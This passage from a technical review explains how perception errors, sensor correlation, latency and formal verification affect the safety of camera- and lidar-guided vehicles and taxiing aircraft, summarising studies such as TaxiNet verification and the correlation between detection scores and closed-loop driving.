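The tracker may reject the next lidar reading too, because the camera keeps supplying detections with the same error, and each one the tracker accepts keeps the filter's uncertainty, P, small. Without new measurements, P would grow and the gate would widen. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) describes a related problem in filters for curved or otherwise nonlinear motion. Their approximations can make the reported uncertainty shrink much faster than the true error, which leaves the filter less able to correct itself later. More precise sensors can then make the estimate worse.

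A wider gate lets in more false detections and more detections of neighbouring objects, so it isn't a complete solution. A tight gate can also discard a correct measurement when the object moves unexpectedly, for example by braking much harder than the motion model allows.

### Redundant sensors with shared blind spots

Redundancy is the usual answer to an unreliable component. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the case for separate sensing channels, so that a failure in one does not bring down the whole system. If each of two channels fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability p². With a correlation of ρ between their failures, the probability becomes

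p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two channels each fail with probability p = 1% and their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.6, it is about 0.6%, which is 60 times as high and not much better than a single channel. This ratio grows as the channels improve, reaching about 6,000 at p = 0.01%.

The value of 0.6 comes from an experiment by Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* They trained pairs of image classifiers with increasingly different training data, architectures and starting weights. The errors of even the most different networks had a correlation close to 0.6. Training the networks to fail on different images could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Simulated "sensors" that viewed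 a three-dimensional digit from different sides reduced the correlation more efficiently, though still not enough to justify multiplying the failure probabilities. The experiment used small academic datasets of characters and everyday objects, so the exact figure may not apply to a car.

Cameras and lidar work on different physical principles, so one might hope that they miss objects nearly independently. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes, with 187,544 labelled objects, and recorded which objects each detector found. The table compares the share of objects that both missed with the share expected if their misses were independent, which is the product of the two miss rates.

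| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Both sensors miss distant objects more often, but distance does not explain all of the overlap in their misses, because the overlap also appears within each distance band. The ratio of joint misses to the number expected if the sensors failed independently is highest at close range, at 1.8. Adding lidar still helps a great deal, cutting the camera's misses within 10 m from 18.7% to 5.2%. Across all distances, the figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the sensors' misses, lower than between Gottschalk and colleagues' networks. The miss rates are high partly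 because detections with boxes placed too inaccurately counted as misses.

Some common causes lie outside the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that sun glare can blind a camera without affecting a radar, but that calibration and software faults are not confined to one sensor in this way. A calibration error can shift one sensor's objects relative to another's while both sensors appear healthy. Frozen or late frames can corrupt the data before the fusion software receives it.

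### How much delay a loop can tolerate

A steering loop becomes unstable once the delay exceeds its delay margin, which engineers can calculate.

When a car weaves gently from side to side around its path, the tracker measures the offset, the controller steers against it, and the car moves in response. This response is strong for slow weaving but weak for fast weaving, because a car can't move sideways that quickly. The *crossover frequency*, ω, is the frequency in between at which the response is exactly as large as the weave that caused it. If the response at this frequency also came so late that it pushed the car outwards instead of back, the weaving would sustain itself. The *phase margin*, φ, is the additional lag, expressed as an angle, that would cause this.

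A delay of τ seconds leaves the size of the response unchanged and adds a lag of ωτ radians. The loop reaches its limit when ωτ = φ, so

delay margin = φ/ω

With a phase margin of 60 degrees (about 1.05 radians), the delay margin is 0.52 s at a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second and 0.21 s at 5 radians per second. A controller that corrects errors more quickly therefore needs fresher measurements. The rule of correcting an offset at a rate of k times the offset has a crossover frequency of k and a phase margin of 90 degrees, or π/2 radians, which is why its limit is kτ = π/2.

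If the engineers allowed for no delay in their design, the total delay from the camera, detector, tracker, planner and steering hardware must stay within the 0.21 s limit. The car will sway noticeably at delays well below that limit.

A tracker can compensate for much of a known delay by projecting each object's position forward in time, but a varying delay requires accurate time stamps. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, and the software assumes frames are 0.1 s apart. If the camera takes one frame 0.15 s after the last, the distance shrinks by 3 m instead of 2 m, and the software calculates a closing speed of 30 m/s. Timing faults have caused problems in practice. Tesla recalled cars in 2021 over a communication fault between two chips, and NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity lurched on its sixth flight after losing a single image.

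### Scoring a detector when its answer arrives

Most detector benchmarks compare the output for an image with the objects in that image, however long the detector took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a benchmark that plays a video in real time and, at every frame, compares the detector's latest finished output with where the objects are at that moment. If a detector takes 0.2 s to process an image, its output is scored against the objects' positions at least 0.2 s after that image was captured.

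They labelled every frame of street videos recorded at 30 frames a second and ran existing detectors on a single graphics processor. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, draws accurate boxes and raises fewer false alarms. An accurate detector that took 0.7 s per image scored 38.0 in the ordinary test and 6.2 in the streaming one. A detector fast enough to finish within one frame also scored poorly, at 6.0, because it had to work on very small images.

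A medium-speed detector, at 57 milliseconds (ms) per image, scored 12.0. The other gains came from the software around it:

- Scheduling raised the score to 13.0. The system sometimes waited for a fresh frame instead of starting on one that would soon be out of date.
- Linking detections over time and projecting them forward with a Kalman filter raised it to 16.7.
- With the filter in place, a slower and more accurate detector (93 ms) became the better choice, at 17.8.

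Even with unlimited simulated processors, the score reached only 20.3. The change of detector in the last step is good evidence that the handover matters. The best detector depended on whether a forecasting filter followed it, so teams that chose their components separately would have picked the wrong one. The fall from 38.0 to 6.2 is weaker evidence of danger on the road, because average precision penalizes any box that no longer overlaps its object well, even around distant cars that pose no threat, and few engineers would put a 0.7-second detector in a car.

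Later detectors did much better. *StreamYOLO* (2022) trained a fast network to predict where objects would be in the next frame and, with extra training data, scored 42.3 on the same dataset. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended this kind of test to three-dimensional detection from cameras, with randomly varying delays. Even a fast network can occasionally be late. In measurements by *DaDe* (2022), StreamYOLO took 23.5 ms on average but up to 69.1 ms, which is more than two frames. In a more heavily delayed setting, the average was 63 ms and the maximum 121 ms.

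### Latency in large driving models

Large models that use language or predict future video have made latency a bigger problem again. In many closed-loop tests, latency doesn't affect the results because the simulator pauses while the model computes. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, includes this pause under its standard rules. In *SWIFT*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran it with the traffic moving while their own driving model computed.

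| Delay before commands take effect | Driving score (out of 100) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 56.4% |
| 0.1 s | 75.6 | 52.1% |
| 0.5 s | 50.2 | 16.7% |
| 1 s | 11.3 | 0.9% |

The other models in their comparison that report a latency for this benchmark need between 0.6 and 2.5 s per decision. The table doesn't directly give their real-time scores, because a longer delay in this test also meant fewer decisions, and the car kept its old commands until new ones took effect. Many large models output a path covering several seconds, and a conventional controller with fresh speed and heading data can keep following that path while the model computes the next one. This helps keep the steering stable, but it doesn't help the car react to a pedestrian who steps out after the camera took the image.

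Wang and colleagues' solution divides the work between two networks. A large network updates its representation of the scene once a second in the background, and a small one combines that representation with the newest images ten times a second. The small network takes 110 ms, slightly longer than the 100 ms available. When they blocked the small network's access to the newest images, the driving score fell by 10.8 points.

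Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, measured the benefit of fresh commands more directly. They started from a driving model built on a seven-billion-parameter language model, which took 89 ms per step in a simulator that needed a command every 50 ms. The original system ran the model at every second step and repeated its last command in between. They added a small network that could respond at every step, then tested it both at every step and at every second step. Fresh commands at every step raised the share of each route completed from 82.1% to 94.0% and reduced red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. The overall driving score did not improve, partly because a car that travels further has more chances to collide with traffic. They ran the slower setting only once, so small differences between the two settings mean little.

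Large models aren't always slow. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cut the time its model needed to produce a path from 361 to 48 ms, and the driving score rose slightly, from 90.7 to 91.0. Two other language-based models in its comparison took 34 and 65 ms.

A single latency figure can still be misleading because latency varies with the model's workload. The seven-billion-parameter system took 59 ms with ten past frames in its memory and 169 ms with a hundred, so it could meet its time limit at the start of a drive and exceed it later. *SlackDrive* (2026) treats latency as also dependent on the processor's state, and adjusts the amount of computation at each step accordingly.

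Quoted timing figures also tend to cover only the model's own computation. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested driving models on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 s. The highest-scoring model met the deadline on computing time alone but missed it once image input and plan output were included. Because the system accepted a new image only every half second, almost all its plans came 1.5 s apart. Computing time can therefore rule a model out but cannot show that it is fit for use.

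Latency is a problem for general-purpose models too. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had four of them steer a Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course of cones. The car could keep moving, at up to 3.5 m/s, while a model decided on its next command. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, in just under five minutes after one failed attempt, and no other model got halfway. Acting on old images was one of the common failures. In earlier experiments with general-purpose models, robots waited for each answer, which is acceptable for an arm at a table but not for a car in traffic.

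In the DrivingBench team's first design, each model planned a path from an image. In one test, the car moved 2.4 m while the model was planning, and the software rejected a valid turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the path. The team then had the software shift each path to the car's current position, which stopped the rejections but hid the delay from the models. They eventually replaced paths with simple steering and speed commands and added a time stamp and the image's age to every reply. They did not compare these designs under controlled conditions, so it is unclear how much the extra information improved the driving.

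## Formal verification: proving properties of a camera-guided loop

Test drives cover only the situations that arise in them. With formal verification, engineers try to prove mathematically that a system is safe in every situation within a stated range. For a closed loop, they can calculate either every state the machine could reach or the probability that it reaches an unsafe one.

Many studies of camera-guided loops use TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. A camera on the right wing photographs the ground ahead. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between its direction and the centreline. A simple controller uses these estimates to steer. Researchers have studied several versions of the network, so their results do not all apply to the same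 software.

### Calculating every state the aircraft can reach

*Reachability analysis* starts from a set of possible states and calculates a set that must contain every state the machine could be in one step later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of the sets extends past the edge of the runway, the machine cannot leave the runway from any state in the first set.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues analysed a version of TaxiNet in which the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s. The controller steers back by 0.74 degrees for each metre of offset and 0.44 degrees for each degree of heading error. Because the state is only two numbers, offset and heading error, they could divide all the states into small rectangular cells and analyse each one.

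In an invented example cell, the aircraft is 2.0 to 2.2 m right of the centreline and points 1 to 2 degrees further right. The example assumes for now that the network reads both values perfectly. One second later, the offset is between 2.09 and 2.37 m. The controller steers left by 1.92 to 2.51 degrees, which in this model changes the heading by about the same angle in one second. The verification software pairs the largest heading error with the weakest steering and the smallest with the strongest, so the new heading lies between 1.51 degrees left and 0.08 degrees right.

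In reality, an aircraft that points further right also gets stronger steering, so the true range is 0.36 to 1.07 degrees left. The calculated range contains the true one, so any proof of safety based on it is valid. But the calculated range is more than twice as wide, and the excess can build up over many steps until the calculated set crosses the runway's edge even though no real path does. The result is then inconclusive. Smaller cells reduce the excess but take more computing time.

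### Why images are difficult

With an imperfect network, the software has to find the weakest and strongest steering that any image from a given cell could cause. It has an equation for how the aircraft moves, but none for the images the camera could take from a particular position. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) call this gap a central challenge in verifying a vision-based landing system. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that there is no established method for modelling the range of real images.

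Engineers cannot prove safety for every possible image. Katz and colleagues' version of TaxiNet uses greyscale images of 8 × 16 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible images. Almost none of them look like a runway, and the network's output for the others is irrelevant to safety. Engineers therefore need to describe the plausible images, and the value of a proof depends on how accurate that description is.

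### Searching for failures in a simulator

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures instead of trying to prove there were none. They ran TaxiNet in the X-Plane flight simulator and varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It met this requirement in 55% of about 4,000 random runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

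Some causes were easy to identify. The system did badly in dim early-morning light, and it veered off where a second runway crossed the first and interrupted its markings. Its erratic performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the image after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared.

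When the failed runs were repeated with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the controller was good enough when it had correct information. These could still be interface failures, because a controller designed for the network's actual errors might also have prevented some of them.

Retraining the network on the same number of images, drawn from the full range of conditions, raised the success rate to 82%. A version trained with extra emphasis on the runway crossing and the start of the runway reached 86% and left the runway in only 0.5% of runs. This version still typically strayed several metres at the crossing, and elsewhere it did worse than the other retrained networks. Continuing to train the 82% network with added images of the crossing lowered its success rate to 73%.

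### Replacing the camera with an image generator

To make a proof possible, Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates runway images. They trained it as a generative adversarial network on 10,000 simulated images, with one network producing images while another tried to distinguish them from the simulated ones. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's offset and heading, plus two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. Joining the generator to TaxiNet produces a single network with four inputs, which existing verification software can analyse.

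They divided the states into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering commands in each. For every starting point on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, they proved that the aircraft settles in a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds. They could not prove that it stays within the runway's edges from some starting points close to the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has too little room to turn.

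The proof covers only images the generator can produce, but it covers all of them at every step, including any sequence of unfavourable ones. Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the closest generated one, which is a useful check but not a guarantee. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because extreme values often gave faulty images. All the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore does not apply to the dim mornings and moving shadows that caused failures in Fremont and colleagues' simulations.

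*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduced the excess from combining extremes by treating several steps of the loop as one calculation, which preserves the link between heading and steering. In a taxiing test with cells twice as wide and twice as high, single-step methods could not prove safety at 3 seconds, but a two-step calculation could.

### Replacing the camera and network with a table of errors

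A worst-case proof does not show how likely a failure is. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, calculated that probability for a larger version of TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network makes each error.

They divided the offset into five bands and the heading into three, then compared the network's estimates with the true values for 11,108 images. The estimates fell in the correct offset band for 62% of images and the correct heading band for 70%. When the aircraft was far to the left, the network placed it in the centre band in 38% of images. It confused left and right in only 8 of the 7,024 images taken off-centre.

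A *probabilistic model checker*, software that adds up the probabilities of all possible sequences of events, can combine this table with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft. In a short example calculated from the published tables, the aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. Errors by the network make the controller turn it right about 27% of the time. The aircraft is then right of the centreline and pointing right, and from there the controller turns it right again 3.7% of the time, past the 35-degree limit. The chance of exceeding the limit within two steps is therefore about 1% (0.27 × 0.037). The model is so coarse that two wrong turns are enough to exceed the limit, so the 1% figure is weak evidence about a real aircraft.

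The method scales well to large networks because the table depends only on the network's outputs. The model checker analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of test images, but this analysis could not get beyond four steps in two hours. They used the same approach to assess a runtime monitor that discards suspect images.

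They assume that the test images are representative and that conditions do not change. The model also draws a new error at each step based only on the aircraft's current state, so it can understate the risk from persistent errors, such as those caused by a shadow that stays in view. Katz and colleagues' worst-case proof avoids this weakness because it allows the same error to occur at every step.

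Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, relax the assumption that conditions stay the same. They give each error probability a range instead of a single value, and the model checker uses the least favourable values within those ranges. When the system moves to a new environment, they collect data there and calculate a confidence level that the new error probabilities fall within the ranges. The original safety result then holds in the new environment with that level of confidence.

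Peper and colleagues tested this method on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, with a neural network that estimates its position from images. The method reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones. But it needs measurements of the car's true position in the new environment, so it can't certify conditions nobody has sampled. The strict guarantee depends on the lowest confidence across all states. The researchers found that value too sensitive to sparse data and used the median in practice, which can hide a poor match in up to half of the states.

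A simplified model can also make a system look safer than it is. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) addresses this by seeking perception models that never lead verification to overestimate the system's probability of safety.

### Perception contracts

Another approach starts with the controller and works out how accurate perception has to be. Suppose a TaxiNet aircraft points straight down the runway and must never steer away from the centreline. If it is 4 m to the right and the network estimates the heading correctly, the controller steers left as long as the estimated position is right of the centreline, so an error of almost 4 m is acceptable. At 0.2 m from the centreline, the error has to be less than 0.2 m. If the network estimates the heading as 1 degree too far left, the allowable offset error shrinks by about 0.6 m, so at 0.2 m the aircraft would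 steer the wrong way even with a perfect offset estimate.

A *perception contract* is a specification of this kind that gives, for each state, the set of estimates the perception model may output. Every estimate in the set must keep the closed loop safe, and the set must contain every estimate the model actually outputs.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, developed a way to construct such sets. They applied it to a simulated car that follows a lane and a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, not to TaxiNet. For the car, they proceeded as follows:

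1. They chose a safety rule that the controller could satisfy with perfect perception, such as that the car's combined error in position and heading must never increase.
2. They divided the car's possible offsets and headings into cells.
3. In each cell, they used at least 300 images to fit a linear formula for the network's typical estimate, given the true values. This accounts for consistent bias.
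4. They calculated how far an estimate could be from this typical value before the controller's response would break the rule. The smallest such distance in the cell became the radius of the permitted set.
5. They inserted the permitted sets into the controller's code in place of the camera and network, and used software to check that the rule always held.
6. They measured how often the real network's estimates fell within the permitted sets.

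The first five steps give a proof, but the last only measures how often the network's estimates fall within the permitted sets. With the finest division, into 160 cells, several cells had more than 90% of estimates within the permitted set. Close to the centreline, the permitted sets shrank almost to nothing, as in the TaxiNet example, and the network could not stay within them. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less serious because the car is already where it should be. They also warn against treating the percentages as probabilities of safety, because the test images may not occur in the same proportions on a real road.

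Contracts address interface failures directly because they state what the controller requires from perception, and engineering teams could use them as written requirements. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended them to a landing aircraft and a drone flying through gates, with up to 12 state variables, and identified circumstances, such as a low sun, that might make the system unsafe. The second condition remains unproved. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes checking it against data, because the perception system and its dependence on the environment are too complex for a proof.

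### From an estimate back to the possible true states

A perception contract starts from the true state, which a machine doesn't know while it is operating, so an *inverse perception contract* starts from the estimate and returns a set of true states that could have produced it. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small neural network to do this for a drone that had to find a landing pad. They used 5,000 measurements for which they knew the pad's true position. For each estimate, the network outputs an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that should contain the pad. The training penalizes ellipsoids that miss the pad. It also penalizes large ones, because an ellipsoid that filled the room would always contain the pad but wouldn't help the drone find it.

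The drone landed only if the ellipsoid fitted within a 10 × 10 × 5 cm box. Otherwise it flew to the near side of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all ten trials. When Sun and colleagues had the same landing software treat every estimate as almost exact, it failed in nine out of ten.

Ten trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the difference is large, and the camera and detector were the same in both cases. Reporting the uncertainty prevented the failures, so these were interface failures. The drone used conventional software to locate a printed marker on the pad, so the failures did not depend on learned perception. The main source of error was a timing mismatch between the camera and the system that tracked the drone's position.

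The ellipsoids were reliable only under the conditions of the training data. They missed the pad in 0.19% of test measurements with the original camera settings, but in 11% when Sun and colleagues enlarged the camera's buffer, which delayed the images. The researchers also proved a limit on the error rate, but that limit rises with the number of network parameters per training example. With about 11,000 parameters and 5,000 examples, it is probably too loose to be useful.

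### Better image models and larger networks

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates how images change under explicit geometric transformations instead of using a learned generator. The resulting bounds on the images are proven, provided the transformations describe everything that can change in the scene.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept the learned generator but replaced its unexplained extra inputs with physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of conditions. Their smallest generator for TaxiNet has 50,000 parameters and reproduced unseen images more accurately than Katz and colleagues' original generator, which had 2.76 million. They did not repeat the taxiing proof with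 this smaller generator.

Instead, they verified a simulated car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 × 32 pixels. With an existing greyscale generator, an earlier method had reached no conclusion for 3,868 of 10,000 cells. The new method settled all 10,000 in 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, proving 6,536 safe and finding at least one failure in each of the other 3,464. With their own colour generator, they settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and nearly all of the rest had not yet been analysed.

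These networks are still small. The colour result used a perception network with 98,000 parameters, while Mitra, Pasareanu and colleagues (2025) note in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that vision networks can have billions. Akinwande and colleagues also tried a 1.73-million-parameter network that uses attention, a common design in modern vision models. In about ten hours of computing, they proved 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the smaller network, but the larger network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate. They also trained their generator on simulated images, and no proof connects it to a real camera.

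## Closed-loop experiments: which perception errors change what the machine does

Teams that build perception models usually compare them by their scores on recorded data. A better score doesn't always mean a safer vehicle, because some errors never affect the brakes and others cause a crash. Researchers have tested the link between scores and safety mainly by letting many models drive in a simulator and comparing the outcomes with the scores, or by feeding a controller deliberate errors and recording what it does.

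### What the usual scores count

To calculate *average precision*, evaluation software ranks a detector's outputs from most to least confident. It then works down the list, tracking recall (the share of labelled objects found so far) and precision (the share of detections so far that are correct). Average precision is the mean precision across all levels of recall.

nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to that of a labelled object of the same class. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the protocol, which uses distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. Averaging over these limits and ten object classes gives the mean average precision, or mAP. The *nuScenes detection score* (NDS) also rewards accurate detections:

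NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of five accuracy terms) / 10

Each accuracy term is one minus the average error in position, size, heading, speed or an attribute such as whether a car is parked, with a minimum of zero. A detector with an mAP of 0.6 and an average error of 0.3 on all five terms scores (3 + 3.5)/10 = 0.65.

Neither score depends on whether an object is in the car's way. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that missing a distant parked car that may cover only a few pixels lowers the score as much as missing a car that brakes hard just ahead. Missing a pedestrian affects the score differently from missing a car only because the dataset contains different numbers of each. The nuScenes validation set has about 122,000 object labels, from two labelled frames per second. A detector that missed one pedestrian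 ahead for an entire 20-second scene would miss 40 of those labels, which would barely change its score.

Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles from each scene. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) stayed about the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

Philion and colleagues proposed measuring how much a detector's errors change a planner's output. They trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. The network divides the road into 0.3-metre cells and gives a probability for each. They run it once with the labelled objects, which gives probabilities p, and once with the detector's output, which gives q. The score, called PKL, adds up p × ln(p/q) over all cells and time steps, so perfect detection scores zero.

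Suppose the car can only continue or stop, and the planner gives continuing a 90% probability when it receives the correct objects. If a phantom car ahead reduces that probability to 10%, the score is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.8. If a missed parked car reduces it to 89%, the score is about 0.0005.

In a test of the measure, online workers judged which of two flawed detections was more dangerous, using pairs that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite order. Their judgments matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses, covering 75 scenes. The test measured how well PKL matches people's intuitions, not whether it predicts crashes, and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

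*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests the planner by adding a hypothetical object at one location after another and checking whether the planned action changes. It analyses a braking rule in which the most urgent object sets the level of braking. Under this rule, missing an object changes the action only if the object is within a corridor ahead of the car. The corridor is shorter when the car is already slowing down, and it disappears when the car is braking at the hardest level, because another object can't make it brake harder. At that point, only a false or misplaced detection can change the action.

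The system used the method to decide which parts of an image to examine at high resolution. With about a quarter of the pixels, it chose the same action as with the full high-resolution image in about 98% of frames. However, the full-image action was only a reference and could itself be wrong.

Such scores depend on the planner. According to *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), two scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Instead of using a planner, Kaul and colleagues estimate how much effort, mainly braking, the car would need to avoid a collision given each error.

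### Do the scores predict driving?

In an early test, Codevilla, López and colleagues (*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, 2018) trained 45 end-to-end models to steer directly from camera images and had them drive to destinations in the CARLA simulator. They compared each model's success rate with its average squared steering error on recordings of an expert driver. Among the better half of the models, the correlation was only 0.39. Two models had similar errors, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

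The correlation rose to 0.77 when the test recordings included images from two side-facing cameras. These images resemble what a car sees after its mistakes take it off the expert's path.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 model variants on 36 longer routes with more complex traffic. They used CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The two error measures that had worked best for Codevilla and colleagues had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with this score. A new measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain reached 0.69. In tests with small real vehicles, however, the ordinary unweighted error predicted the driving score better than the new measure did on the longer outdoor routes.

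Results were more encouraging for detectors in a modular system. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same driving software, leaving the tracker, planner and controller unchanged. The software drove 36 CARLA routes of about 1.5 km with each detector.

| Study | Score on recorded data | Driving outcome | Correlation |
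|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, front camera | Success rate | 0.39 |
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, three cameras | Success rate | 0.77 |
| Aich and colleagues | Uncertainty-weighted error | Driving score | 0.69 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Average precision | Driving score | 0.81 |
| Schreier and colleagues | NDS | Driving score | 0.85 |
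| Schreier and colleagues | Change in planned path | Driving score | 0.78 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Average precision | Number of collisions | 0.90 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Change in planned path | Number of collisions | 0.77 |

When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight, average precision predicted collisions even better, at 0.955. But it predicted the driving score less well, because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of their route. The measures based on the planned path did worse than ordinary average precision, which suggests that planner-aware scores aren't always better, although the comparison didn't include PKL.

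The correlations may well be weaker in practice. Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores from the same drives whose outcomes they were predicting, so the scores already reflected how each detector had affected the car's path. Half of the detectors were half-trained versions of the others, which widened the range of quality and made a correlation easier to find. With 16 detectors, a measured correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.95, so the ranking of the scores is uncertain. All the tests used the same planner. The scores seem good enough to reject a poor detector in about four minutes instead of three days of simulated driving, but they don't establish that a high-scoring detector is safe.

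### Injecting errors on purpose

Comparing whole detectors doesn't reveal which of their errors caused the crashes. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues therefore altered the information passed from perception to the controller. A simulated car had to cross a one-way street where five other vehicles had the right of way. Its controller predicted gaps in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to cross during one. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with the injection software switched on.

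The car crashed in about 1% of the runs without injected errors. The table shows how each type of error multiplied the odds of a collision. At rates this low, five times the odds means nearly five times as many crashes.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to runs without injected errors |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 |
| Blind area 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 |
| Vehicle positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 |
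| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 |
| Information 0.29 or 0.58 s late | 1.8 |
| All distances wrong by the same random proportion | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The ranking partly reflects this particular junction, where traffic came from the left. Rotating the vehicles' apparent positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while no leftward rotation had a significant effect. A delay of 0.58 s tripled the odds, but a delay of 0.29 s had no significant effect.

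The effect of persistence probably applies more widely. In some runs, the software injected errors at random, independently in each processing cycle. In others, it either injected an error at the start and kept it until the end, or injected none. On average, both methods corrupted about the same share of cycles. The scattered errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.3 and the persistent ones by 3.9. This agrees with the calculation for correlated misses, in which a detector's miss rate matters less than whether its misses come in a row. Across both methods, injecting errors with a probability of 1% or 5% did not significantly change the odds, while a probability of 50% multiplied them by 8.5.

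Nascimento and colleagues also report that the car passed about 1.6 m closer to other vehicles when injection was switched on, but the injected errors can't fully explain this, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way. In the runs designed for persistent errors, the probability of injecting one was between 1% and 50%, and about 82% of the runs contained no injected error. Yet the average gap across all of these runs was 1.73 m smaller than without injection. For the runs with errors to account for the whole difference, their gap would have had to shrink by about 9.5 m, more than the original gap of 8.6 m. The collision figures don't show the same problem, since the odds of a collision did not rise at low injection rates.

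*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) injected errors upstream of automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control in simulated highway and city traffic. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 s on the highway, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. Braking started 0.6 s late on average because the controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared. This looks like an interface failure, since the controller could have responded sooner if the tracker had kept the vehicle's history through the gap.

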